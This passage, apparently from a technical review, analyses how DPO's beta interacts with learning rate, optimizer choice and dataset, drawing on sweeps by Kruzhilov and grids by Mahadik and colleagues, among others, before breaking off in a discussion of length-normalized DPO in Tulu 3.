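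Gradient clipping has a weaker effect. It shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a cap, and the norm is β times the length of h. Initially, h had a length of about 89 in Kruzhilov's Qwen3-4B run and 3.4 in his Mamba-2 run. With a cap of 1, clipping would begin at a β of about 0.011 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. Kruzhilov notes that clipping raises β_crit by making the gradient smaller. But a gradient of length 1 spread over 33 million weights still has a root mean square about 17,000 times Adam's default ε, so clipping hardly changes Adam's step.

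Clipping can also make Adam's updates depend on beta, although this is an inference that Kruzhilov doesn't test. At beta 0.1, the Qwen3-4B gradients would start at about nine times the cap, so clipping would give every early batch's gradient the same length. At beta 0.01, they would start just below the cap and keep their different lengths. Beta would therefore affect how much each batch counts in Adam's running averages. It would also affect how Adam responds to saturation, because a gradient that starts at nine times the cap can shrink ninefold before Adam receives a smaller one.

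Whether beta affects weight decay depends on the implementation. AdamW applies the decay separately from the adaptive step, as *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proposed, so beta has no effect on it. Zhuang and colleagues show that AdamW remains scale-free for any amount of decay when ε is zero. The older method adds a penalty λθ to the gradient before Adam rescales it, which gives βh + λθ = β(h + (λ/β)θ). Adam cancels the outer β, leaving an effective penalty of λ/β. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore make the penalty ten times as strong relative to the preference gradient.

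AdamW's weight decay is also tiny at typical DPO learning rates. If the learning rates over all steps sum to 5e-4 and the decay coefficient is 0.1, it shrinks each weight by about 0.005% over the run.

Warmup does not restore the factor of beta that Adam cancels from the front of the gradient, because it scales the learning rate by the same schedule whatever beta is. It does delay saturation. A linear warmup over 150 steps adds up to about 75 steps at the full learning rate, so the margin reaches 1/β roughly 75 steps later than it would without warmup. With RMSprop, warmup also offsets the oversized early steps that Kingma and Ba attribute to its uncorrected averages, though those steps are too large by the same factor at every beta. Kruzhilov used warmup in his runs but did not vary warmup and beta together, so these conclusions rest on the update rules alone.

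## Controlled experiments that vary beta and learning rate

Under SGD, training with a very small beta should barely change a model, because beta multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 at betas of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, with all other settings fixed. The runs used SGD with a peak learning rate of 2e-4 and a batch size of 24. Each run made six passes over 36,299 preference pairs, or 9,078 steps. He repeated the comparison with five random seeds and, as in all his experiments, trained only LoRA weights.

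### The HelpSteer3 sweep

At the first logged step, the mean absolute gradient was 4.1e-6 at beta 0.0005 and 1.6e-5 at beta 0.002. The gradient divided by beta was about 0.0082 at all four betas, varying by roughly 2% while beta varied twentyfold. This follows from the chain rule when every run starts from the same model, so the result mainly confirms that the code matches the formula.

How far each model moved is more informative. Kruzhilov estimated the KL divergence by sampling eight answers from the trained model for each of 256 held-out prompts. The final KL per token was 0.04 at beta 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The smallest beta gave the lowest KL, so a smaller beta did not always let the model move further in these runs.

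He then extended the sweep to 14 betas between 0.0005 and 0.3. The table lists ten of them, with the mean margin for each on 1,920 held-out pairs. The last column shows the values from his fitted version of the stopping-margin formula.

| Beta | Seeds | KL per token | Mean margin Δ | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 4 | 0.83 | 122 | 133 |
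| 0.0025 | 5 | 1.00 | 152 | 150 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 0.99 | 152 | 153 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.84 | 120 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.54 | 75 | 94 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.29 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.075 | 2 | 0.07 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 | 12 | 7 |

Both KL and the mean margin peak at a beta of 0.0025 to 0.003. Above the peak, every increase in beta keeps the model closer to the reference, as usually expected. Common choices such as 0.01 and 0.1 are above the peak, at least at this learning rate. The sweep therefore contradicts the general rule that a smaller beta moves the model further, but not the usual advice about typical betas. Kruzhilov didn't compare the quality of the answers across the sweep, so it doesn't show which beta is best.

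### How well the stopping-margin formula fits

The formula, Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), describes one idealised pair, whereas real margins vary widely. At beta 0.0025, the median margin was 87 and the 95th percentile was 708. Kruzhilov therefore multiplied the formula by a free scale factor and fitted it to the 12 betas from 0.0015 upwards, which gave a factor of about 0.35.

The fit put τ, the smallest gradient with a noticeable effect, at 6.37e-4. Reading τ from the position of the peak instead gave 5.99e-4. These values are close, but both come from the same sweep, so he treats their agreement only as an internal consistency check. A third estimate, from the height of the 95th percentile, was 3.94e-4.

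With two adjustable parameters, the formula places the peak correctly and gives the right general shape, but its errors follow a pattern. The fitted margin is about 30% too high at beta 0.02 and about 40% too low at 0.3. At beta 0.001 and below, the formula predicts no movement, but the mean margin reached 28.

The steep rise before the peak may also have another cause. After the third epoch, the run at beta 0.002 overtook the run at 0.01 in gradient size as well as in KL. Saturation alone cannot explain this, because at the final mean margins β σ(−βΔ) is 0.0032 at beta 0.01 but only 0.0009 at beta 0.002. For the run at 0.002 to have the larger gradient, its average ∇Δ must have become roughly four times the other run's. The formula treats the size of ∇Δ as constant. If it grows as the model changes, a run that gets past the slow start will speed up, which would also explain why doubling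 beta from 0.001 to 0.002 more than quadrupled the mean margin.

The theory also predicts that a higher learning rate moves the peak to a smaller beta. Testing this would take a second dense sweep at another learning rate, which Kruzhilov didn't run. The closest evidence is a smaller SGD sweep on HH-RLHF with Qwen2.5-3B, at a learning rate of 1e-3. In that sweep, a beta of 0.001 separated preferred from rejected answers better than 0.01 did, while on HelpSteer3 0.01 did better. This matches the predicted direction, since the learning rate was five times as high as on HelpSteer3, but the model, dataset and batch size also differed.

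### Pairs of runs with the same product

In another set of SGD experiments, Kruzhilov changed beta and the learning rate together so that their product stayed the same. In the main comparison, he trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback for six epochs, once at beta 0.01 with a learning rate of 1e-3 and once at beta 0.02 with 5e-4. He ran each setting with four seeds. The other three comparisons in the table used one seed each.

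| Dataset and model | Beta | Learning rate | Final validation loss | Final KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 | 1e-3 | 0.521 | 0.814 |
| | 0.02 | 5e-4 | 0.522 | 0.278 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 2e-4 | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| | 0.1 | 1e-4 | 0.585 | 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 | 3e-4 | 0.662 | 0.721 |
| | 0.03 | 1e-4 | 0.659 | 0.116 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 | 3e-3 | 0.661 | 4.056 |
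| | 0.015 | 1e-3 | 0.659 | 1.325 |

In the main comparison, the two runs' validation losses differed by at most about 0.005 from the end of the first epoch onward. The model trained at beta 0.01 had 2.9 to 4.1 times the KL of the other over that period, a difference that the loss curves alone did not show.

HH-RLHF is a partial exception. Its validation losses ended close together but differed by up to 0.03 earlier, and its training losses never met. Kruzhilov attributes this to noisy preference labels, the threefold difference in beta, and the large distance both models moved.

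On HelpSteer3, the KL ratio was about ten, although the betas differed only by a factor of two. The exact ratio is uncertain because the model trained at beta 0.1 stayed so close to the reference that its first KL estimate was slightly negative, which is impossible for the true value. A large ratio is still plausible, since in the dense sweep on the same dataset, lowering beta from 0.3 to 0.075 raised KL more than sixfold while less than doubling the mean margin.

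The two UltraFeedback models also differed in answer quality. On AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, the model trained at beta 0.01 had a length-controlled win rate of 48.6%, and the one trained at 0.02 had 62.4%. The model trained at 0.02 also scored about two points higher on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. Kruzhilov repeated the comparison with an algebraically equivalent loss and matching step sizes and got win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance variation between a few random seeds.

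The model that moved less scored higher, but this doesn't establish that 0.02 is the better beta, because the run at 0.01 also had twice the learning rate. Either change could have lowered its score. Separating the two effects would require running beta 0.01 with a learning rate of 5e-4 and beta 0.02 with 1e-3. Kruzhilov also gives no score for the model before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the lower-scoring run made the model worse or just improved it less.

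### Why the loss cannot rank runs with different betas

The DPO loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin, βΔ, so two models with equal losses at different betas may not have moved equally far. A run with a smaller margin can even have a lower loss. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, a pair at the mean margin has a loss of 0.52 at beta 0.0025 and 0.18 at beta 0.075, although the margin is about seven times larger at beta 0.0025. For pairs that the model gets wrong, a higher beta increases the loss at a given margin. At a margin of −20, the loss is 0.72 at beta 0.0025 and 1.70 at beta 0.075. The average loss over a dataset depends on the mix of positive and negative margins, so no simple correction makes losses at different betas comparable.

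In the Adam runs where Kruzhilov divided the DPO loss by beta, the model trained at beta 0.015 favoured the preferred answers least, yet it had the lowest loss when he scored the models with the ordinary DPO loss. At beta 0, the ordinary loss is log 2 for every model.

Using the same coefficient to score every run avoids the problem. Kruzhilov reports −log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)), which contains neither the run's own beta nor the reference model. On HelpSteer3, this score was best at betas of 0.0025 and 0.003, where the mean margin was also largest. The score measures how strongly a model separates the two answers in each pair, but a model that separates them more strongly may not write better answers.

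Comparing losses only between runs with the same beta also removes the scaling problem, but the loss may still be a poor guide to quality. Mahadik and colleagues ranked learning rates by validation loss separately at each beta, then compared the rankings with combined scores on 11 benchmarks. Across five Qwen3 model sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and high scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67. They also picked the run with the lowest loss from the whole grid. On chat benchmarks, that run was on average 62% of the way from the best run to the worst, and for the 0.6-billion-parameter model it was the worst. They trained each configuration with only one seed, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

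### AdamW at very small betas

Kruzhilov also looked for the coupling under AdamW, using Hugging Face's open-source training library, TRL. He trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback for six epochs with a learning rate of 5e-7, an effective batch size of 16 and five seeds. He tested betas of 1e-8, 7e-7, 1e-6 and 1e-3.

Only the run at beta 1e-3 learned clearly. At the three smaller betas, KL stayed close to zero, which indicates that the models barely moved. The loss also stayed near log 2, but this is weak evidence because at beta 1e-6 even a margin of 100 would lower the loss by only 0.00005. Doubling the learning rate to 1e-6 didn't help the runs at beta 1e-8 and beta 1e-6, while the model at beta 1e-3 again moved appreciably.

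The estimate of β_crit, the threshold below which Adam stops cancelling beta, explains the result at 1e-8, where the first steps would be only about 1.5% of their full size. It fits the result at 1e-6 less well. The steps there should start at about 60% of full size and reach 96% by the end, which predicts a modest delay rather than a failure to learn. The estimate may miss something important because it averages over all the weights. Alternatively, the model may have moved a little, and its KL may look negligible only because the KL of the run at 1e-3 is so much larger. The runs show that AdamW does not protect against an extremely small beta, but they don't confirm the threshold formula.

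Kruzhilov's experiments also provide little evidence about ordinary DPO training. Most developers use betas from 0.01 to 0.5, and even 0.01 is ten thousand times larger than 1e-6. He reports no AdamW sweep with the standard loss in that range, so his experiments don't test the predictions for Adam there. They also don't show where learning begins to fail between 1e-6 and 1e-3, a thousandfold gap.

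### Independent evidence

All the runs on HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF described here come from a single-author preprint from August 2026. They support the claim that beta changes the size of SGD steps, and the equal-product pairs show how misleading loss curves can be. It is much less certain that the peak will be in the same place in other training runs. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and Kruzhilov says that larger models and full fine-tuning still need to be checked.

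As of early October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the preprint or published a reply to it. Mahadik and colleagues, who varied both beta and learning rate in a separate study, do not cite it.

An earlier paper, *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), tested some of the same betas on larger models. It swept 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter models, again with LoRA. In preliminary runs, results were especially sensitive to beta between about 0.006 and 0.015, and they also varied more across seeds in that range. But every model trained for only 200 steps at a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 5e-5. Because the sweep used only one learning rate, it cannot show whether the sensitive range would shift at a different one.

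## Joint grids over beta and learning rate

Only runs that vary beta and learning rate together can show whether the best beta changes with the learning rate. Many searches tune both settings but never vary them together. For example, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) changed one setting at a time and left the other at its default. Accuracy was 73.7% at beta 0.1 and 70.1% at beta 0.01, where the model lost some of its ability to follow instructions. A lower learning rate might have prevented this loss, but the sweep didn't test one with beta 0.01. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used a two-stage search, which chose a learning rate of 5e-6 at beta 0.2 and then found that 0.2 was the best beta at that rate.

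The main evidence on joint tuning comes from the grids that Mahadik and colleagues published in October 2026.

### The Qwen3 and Llama grids

They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The data were 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset from the developers of the open model Olmo 3. Each run made one pass over the data at batch size 128, which took about 2,031 steps. The optimizer was AdamW with the default ε, no weight decay and a cap of 1 on the gradient norm. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly. These are ordinary DPO runs, and their betas are in a range that Kruzhilov's AdamW sweep did not cover.

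Every model was trained with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and beta (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). The Qwen3 models were also trained with extra settings near their most promising learning rates. Including a repeat of the nine-run grid on a second dataset, there were 142 runs, which took 11,849 H100 GPU-hours to train and evaluate.

The extra settings don't always complete a grid. The 4B model has a full grid of 16 runs, with learning rates from 1e-6 to 8e-6 and betas from 0.01 to 0.08, but its runs at 4e-7 and 8e-7 use only beta 0.01. The two smallest models' runs at 8e-6 also use only beta 0.01.

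Mahadik and colleagues scored each model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks that use a judge model: Elo, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard (a set of difficult user prompts). The other seven are static benchmarks, which are scored without a judge and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. To put the benchmarks on a common scale, they subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, then averaged the results for each model.

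In the 16-run block at 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best model would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The worst settings also scored below the SFT checkpoint. If the 176-point gain from DPO refers to the best setting, the worst model was about 120 points below the SFT checkpoint and would beat it about one time in three.

### The best setting at each model size

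The table gives the best learning rate and beta for each model on Dolci, first by the average of all eleven benchmarks and then by the chat and static benchmarks separately.

| Model | All benchmarks | Chat | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
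| Qwen3-14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4e-6, 0.02 | 1e-6, 0.02 | 4e-6, 0.02 |

Across all benchmarks, the best learning rate for Qwen3 falls twentyfold between 1.7B and 14B, while the best beta is always 0.01. But 0.01 is the lowest beta in the grid, so the true optimum may be lower and may change with the learning rate. These runs therefore don't establish that beta can stay fixed while the learning rate is adjusted for model size.

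The gaps in the grid cause a similar problem. At 1.7B, the best setting overall uses a learning rate of 8e-6, which was never paired with a larger beta. If higher learning rates call for larger betas, one of those untested pairs might have done better. The 8B and 14B results are more informative because all three betas were tried at the winning learning rates.

Llama 3.1-8B is the only model whose best overall beta falls between the lowest and highest values tested. Its best beta is 0.02 on both the chat and static benchmarks, but its best learning rate is the lowest tested on the chat benchmarks and the highest tested on the static ones. The difference between the two groups is larger for Qwen3-8B, whose best learning rates differ tenfold. The best setting therefore depends partly on which benchmarks are used.

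The exact winners are also uncertain because each setting had only one training seed. Mahadik and colleagues separately tested how much the winners depend on the choice of benchmarks by resampling the eleven benchmarks and choosing again from the nine shared settings. The original Qwen3 winner won again in 48% to 71% of resamples, depending on model size, compared with the 11% expected from choosing at random. A second judge model produced nearly the same chat rankings from 1.7B upwards, but at 0.6B the two judges' rankings were negatively correlated.

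The study compares settings across models using regret, which is 0 for the best setting in a group and 1 for the worst. On the shared grid, a learning rate of 4e-6 with beta 0.01 was best at both 0.6B and 1.7B. The same pair had a regret of 0.997 at 4B but only 0.287 at 8B. A smooth effect of model size would not produce this pattern, so noise between runs may partly explain it.

The ranking of settings also did not carry over reliably between similarly sized models from different families. Across the nine shared settings, the rank correlation was 0.67 between the smallest Qwen3 and Llama models, but −0.67 between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B and −0.40 between the two 8B models.

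### A second dataset reverses the ranking

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine-run Qwen3 grids on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The next table compares the winners across all benchmarks. The last two columns give the regret from using one dataset's winner on the other.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Dolci winner on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback winner on Dolci |
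|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best setting on each dataset is the worst on the other. Regret is 1 for the worst setting even when all nine are close, so it doesn't measure how much the settings differ in quality. Still, noise is unlikely to make the same two settings swap places between datasets at both sizes.

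The learning rate and beta both rise fourfold between these winners. The constant-product rule would instead pair a fourfold increase in beta with a quarter of the learning rate. The product is 16 times as large, while the ratio of learning rate to beta is unchanged. But the equal ratios give little support to the constant-ratio rule. One winner has the grid's lowest value of both settings and the other has the highest, and both settings span a factor of four, so the ratios had to match. The dataset also changed, whereas both rules describe how to adjust the learning rate when only beta changes.

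The number of steps could account for much of the difference in learning rate. The UltraFeedback runs had about 469 steps, against 2,031 on Dolci. With this schedule, the learning rate summed over all steps is half the peak times the number of steps. This sum is 1.02e-3 for the Dolci winner at 8B and 9.4e-4 for the UltraFeedback winner, a difference of only 8%. Under Adam, the margin initially grows in proportion to the learning rate, so the higher peak on UltraFeedback may simply have made up for the shorter run.

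The explanation fits the 14B results less well. The best 14B learning rate on the full Dolci grid was 4e-7, which gives a budget of 4.1e-4, less than half that of the UltraFeedback winner. At the three smaller sizes, matching the Dolci budget would require UltraFeedback learning rates of roughly 9e-6 to 17e-6, well above the shared grid. The UltraFeedback winners at those sizes do use the grid's highest rate, but this can't confirm a prediction that lies outside the grid.

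The budgets are similar, so they don't explain why beta is four times as large on UltraFeedback. A larger beta should make pairs saturate at smaller margins, which seems to help on this dataset. Answer length may be one reason. The margin sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the same change per token produces a smaller margin on shorter answers, which then need a larger beta to saturate. The runs allowed 4,096 tokens per example on Dolci and 2,048 on UltraFeedback. Noisier preference labels could also favour a larger beta. None of the runs tested these explanations separately.

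All the UltraFeedback winners have the highest learning rate in the grid, and four of the five also have the highest beta. All the Dolci winners have the lowest beta. The results therefore show which side of the tested range did better on each dataset, but not where the optimum is.

### Choosing a setting by validation loss

Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss on Dolci worked poorly on every group of benchmarks. The average regret was 0.62 on chat, 0.50 on the static benchmarks and 0.53 across all eleven benchmarks. If the scores were spread evenly, a random choice would have an average regret of about 0.5.

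Ranking learning rates separately at each beta did not solve the problem. The table gives the rank correlation between low loss and high scores across all benchmarks, both for the whole grid and within each beta. It also includes reward accuracy (the share of training pairs with a positive margin), ranked within each beta.

| Qwen3 size | Loss, whole grid | Loss, within each beta | Reward accuracy, within each beta |
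|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Fixing beta helped considerably at 14B but hurt at 0.6B. Reward accuracy, which doesn't change when the margin is multiplied by beta, ranked the learning rates almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes but failed at 4B and above. The individual correlations are rough because each beta has only a few learning rates to rank.

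Before running the grids, Mahadik and colleagues searched directly for the settings with the lowest validation loss. They used a Bayesian method that chooses new settings based on earlier results, with 20 trials for each Qwen3 size and betas up to 1. The table lists the settings it selected, with the product of beta and learning rate added.

| Qwen3 size | Learning rate | Beta | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
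| 0.6B | 1.83e-5 | 0.0526 | 9.6e-7 |
| 1.7B | 4.69e-5 | 0.0109 | 5.1e-7 |
| 4B | 2.60e-5 | 0.0164 | 4.3e-7 |
| 8B | 5.39e-6 | 0.0638 | 3.4e-7 |
| 14B | 4.38e-6 | 0.0165 | 7.2e-8 |

Beta shows no trend with model size, but the product of beta and learning rate falls with each increase in size. For example, between 4B and 8B the learning rate drops by a factor of 4.8 while beta rises by a factor of 3.9, so their product falls by a factor of about 1.2. This is roughly what the analysis of Adam predicts. If the loss depends on the two settings mainly through their product, many pairs have nearly the same loss, and a search can find a good product without determining either setting precisely.

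The evidence for this reading is weak. Each model size had only one search, and the learning rate itself falls from 1.7B onwards. The beta range for the 0.6B search also started at 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the selected value was close to that 0.05 limit.

The lowest-loss trials did reasonably well on static benchmarks, where their average regret was 0.16 and they ranked first at 4B and 14B. On chat their average regret was 0.39, and at 1.7B the selected trial ranked 16th of 18. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the main grids, because the search used different SFT checkpoints and a different set of candidates.

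### A grid for editing molecules

A chemistry study shows the interaction more clearly. In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to edit molecules, written as strings of text, to improve their properties while keeping their structures similar. Each preference pair contains a better and a worse molecule with the same core structure. They tested every combination of four learning rates and three betas on five tasks, using AdamW, LoRA, a batch size of 128 and three passes over the data.

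The hardest task is to improve four properties at once. The table gives the percentage of test molecules that the model successfully improved, followed by the structural similarity between the original and edited molecules (from 0 to 1). Before DPO, these figures were 51.8% and 0.52.

| Learning rate | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.3 | Beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 53.2%, 0.49 | 52.6%, 0.49 | 51.2%, 0.49 |
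| 1e-6 | 55.2%, 0.47 | 54.4%, 0.48 | 53.6%, 0.48 |
| 5e-6 | 74.4%, 0.35 | 66.4%, 0.39 | 64.6%, 0.39 |
| 1e-5 | 82.0%, 0.27 | 72.6%, 0.32 | 72.2%, 0.34 |

Edits get larger as the learning rate rises and smaller as beta rises, but beta has a noticeable effect only at the two higher learning rates. Across the five tasks, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 changed similarity by at most 0.01 at learning rates of 1e-6 and below, and by 0.07 to 0.09 at 1e-5.

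The analysis of Adam predicts this pattern, because beta matters only once the margins are large enough for pairs to saturate. However, similarity between molecules only indirectly measures how far a model has moved from the reference.

The grid also includes two settings with the same product of beta and learning rate, 5e-7. A learning rate of 5e-6 with beta 0.1 gave a similarity of 0.35 and a success rate of 74.4%, while a learning rate of 1e-6 with beta 0.5 gave 0.48 and 53.6%. The resulting models clearly differ, which agrees with the theory that equal products under Adam can match the loss but not the margin.

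Some settings give almost identical results even though the product of beta and learning rate is very different. Moving from a learning rate of 5e-6 and beta 0.1 to a learning rate of 1e-5 and beta 0.5 changed similarity by no more than 0.02 on any of the five tasks, and the success rate by no more than 2.2 percentage points. In this part of the grid, making beta five times as large roughly offset doubling the learning rate.

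Xiong and colleagues describe a trade-off between improving a molecule's properties and preserving its structure. The near-matching settings suggest that beta and the learning rate mostly move the model along this same trade-off, with little sign that tuning beta achieves anything a suitable learning rate could not. However, they report only one result per task for each setting, on 500 test molecules, so differences of about two percentage points could be due to chance.

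An older grid suggests the same thing. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety preferences with five betas from 0.01 to 0.5, several learning rates, and one or three passes over the data. A separate reward model scored the answers. The experiments, including similar grids for two related methods, took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

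Smaller betas reached higher scores, but their scores also varied more. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend 0.05 as the best balance. They present the DPO results by beta alone, so the best learning rate for each beta isn't visible. But runs at the same beta differ only in learning rate and number of passes, so these settings mattered more when beta was small. The same was true in the molecule grid, where the success rate on the hardest task varied across the four learning rates by 29 percentage points at beta 0.1 and by 21 at beta 0.5.

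### What scores leave unexplained

A grid of benchmark scores can identify a good combination without a theory of why it works. The scores reflect everything the simplified analysis leaves out, such as interactions between pairs, gradient clipping and changes in the model's sensitivity during training. But a low score doesn't show whether the model moved too far or too little. On Dolci, the 8B model did worst with a learning rate of 4e-6 and beta 0.04. The learning rate may have moved it too far from the reference, or the larger beta may have given too little weight to pairs it could still learn from. Measuring KL divergence and the distribution of margins in each run would help distinguish these explanations.

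By contrast, Kruzhilov's experiments measure directly how far the model moves and show how beta affects this under SGD, but the beta that moves a model furthest may not give the best answers. A nine-run grid with the same measurements need not take much compute. The UltraFeedback grid for Qwen3-8B took 255 H100 GPU-hours, including evaluation.

The existing scores could also give a more direct estimate of the interaction. At each Qwen3 size, Mahadik and colleagues fitted a quadratic surface to the chat scores to estimate the preferred learning rate. With x for the logarithm of the learning rate and y for the logarithm of beta, such a surface has the form

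score = a + bx + cy + dx² + ey² + fxy

If e is negative, the best beta at a given learning rate is at y = −(c + fx)/(2e). When f is zero, the best beta is the same at every learning rate. Otherwise, the best y changes with x at a slope of −f/(2e), which is −1 if the best pairs have a constant product and +1 if they have a constant ratio.

Mahadik and colleagues have released the scores of every run, so others can estimate this slope, but the estimate would be imprecise for most of the models. The surface has six coefficients, and the shared grid provides only nine scores to fit them, each from a single seed. Calculating the slope also requires dividing by e, which is hard to estimate where the scores keep improving up to the edge of the grid.

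## What Zephyr, Tulu 2, Tulu 3 and later open recipes tuned

A grid search takes a lot of compute, so developers often borrow their settings from a published model. The papers for three open recipes, Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, report less tuning than Mahadik and colleagues suggest when they cite them as examples of tuning the learning rate and beta for a particular model and dataset. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) compared only different numbers of epochs in *Zephyr*. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) copied Zephyr's settings for Tulu 2 in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports a search over beta and the learning rate, but it never changes both together.

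These recipes date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have overtaken all the models trained with them. The recipes' settings have stayed in use longer, so it is useful to know where they came from.

### Zephyr's settings and their copies

Zephyr is a chat model that Hugging Face built on Mistral 7B. After SFT, Tunstall and colleagues trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. They used AdamW without weight decay, a beta of 0.1 and a batch size of 32. The learning rate rose to 5e-7 over the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly. They report one value for each of these settings and don't mention trying others.

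The paper's grid varies the number of SFT epochs and the number of DPO epochs, rather than beta and learning rate, and uses MT-Bench as the score. One epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO scored best. When SFT lasted longer than one epoch, extra DPO training lowered the score. The best length of DPO training therefore depended on the SFT checkpoint.

Training for more epochs also raises the learning-rate budget, from 5e-4 for one epoch of about 2,000 steps to 1.5e-3 for three epochs. In effect, Tunstall and colleagues tested several budgets at one beta and one peak learning rate. A model trained for one epoch of DPO scored 7.00 on MT-Bench and 86.1% on AlpacaEval, while the final model, trained for three, scored 7.34 and 90.6%.

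They were surprised that the longer run helped, because after one epoch the model already ordered the training pairs almost perfectly. Part of the explanation may be that many pairs had already saturated, in which case the later epochs may have changed the model less than the first one did.

Tulu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, applied the same recipe to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues state that they followed Zephyr's hyperparameters, and their appendix lists the same learning rate, beta, batch size and number of epochs. They halved the SFT learning rate at 70B, from 2e-5 to 1e-5, but kept the DPO learning rate at 5e-7 for every size.

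Ivison and colleagues were surprised that a learning rate of 5e-7 with a beta of 0.1 worked for Tulu 2 at all three sizes. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 11.2 points at 7B, 10.6 at 13B and 8.5 at 70B. MT-Bench also improved at the two larger sizes, but not at 7B. They report no alternative settings, so these results don't show whether this is the best choice at 70B.

DPO lowered Tulu 2's score on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, by 1.9 points at 7B, 13.5 at 13B and 17.8 at 70B. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that were mostly in English. But all three models used the same data, so this alone doesn't explain why the larger ones lost more. A lower learning rate might have limited the drop, but testing that at 70B would have been slow because a single run took about seven days.

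The paper also calls the low learning rate "required for stable and effective DPO training". This was probably the developers' experience, and it agrees with Lambert's account of how DPO caught on, but the paper includes no runs at higher rates to support it.

By 2024, Hugging Face's recommendations differed from the Zephyr paper. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) lists two sets of settings recommended by the Alignment Handbook, the company's public collection of training recipes. Both keep the learning rate at 5e-7 but use a cosine schedule and a batch size of 128. One set, apparently for Zephyr, uses one epoch, and the other, for a model built on Google's Gemma, uses two.

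The list also has a row labelled "eta", with 0.01 for Zephyr and 0.05 for Gemma. These are probably the values of beta, because the paper uses η for a different coefficient, whose value is 0.005. If so, the handbook's Zephyr recipe uses the same data and learning rate as the original, but a tenth of the beta and about 500 steps instead of 6,000. The paper doesn't explain how Hugging Face chose the new values, although the company swept beta when it compared DPO with IPO and KTO.

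### Converting a length-normalized beta

Tulu 3 has a beta of 5, which looks fifty times as large as Zephyr's. But the two numbers have different units, because Tulu 3 uses length-normalized DPO. Write s(y) for log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, and |y| for its number of tokens. The loss is

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) s(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) s(y_l) )

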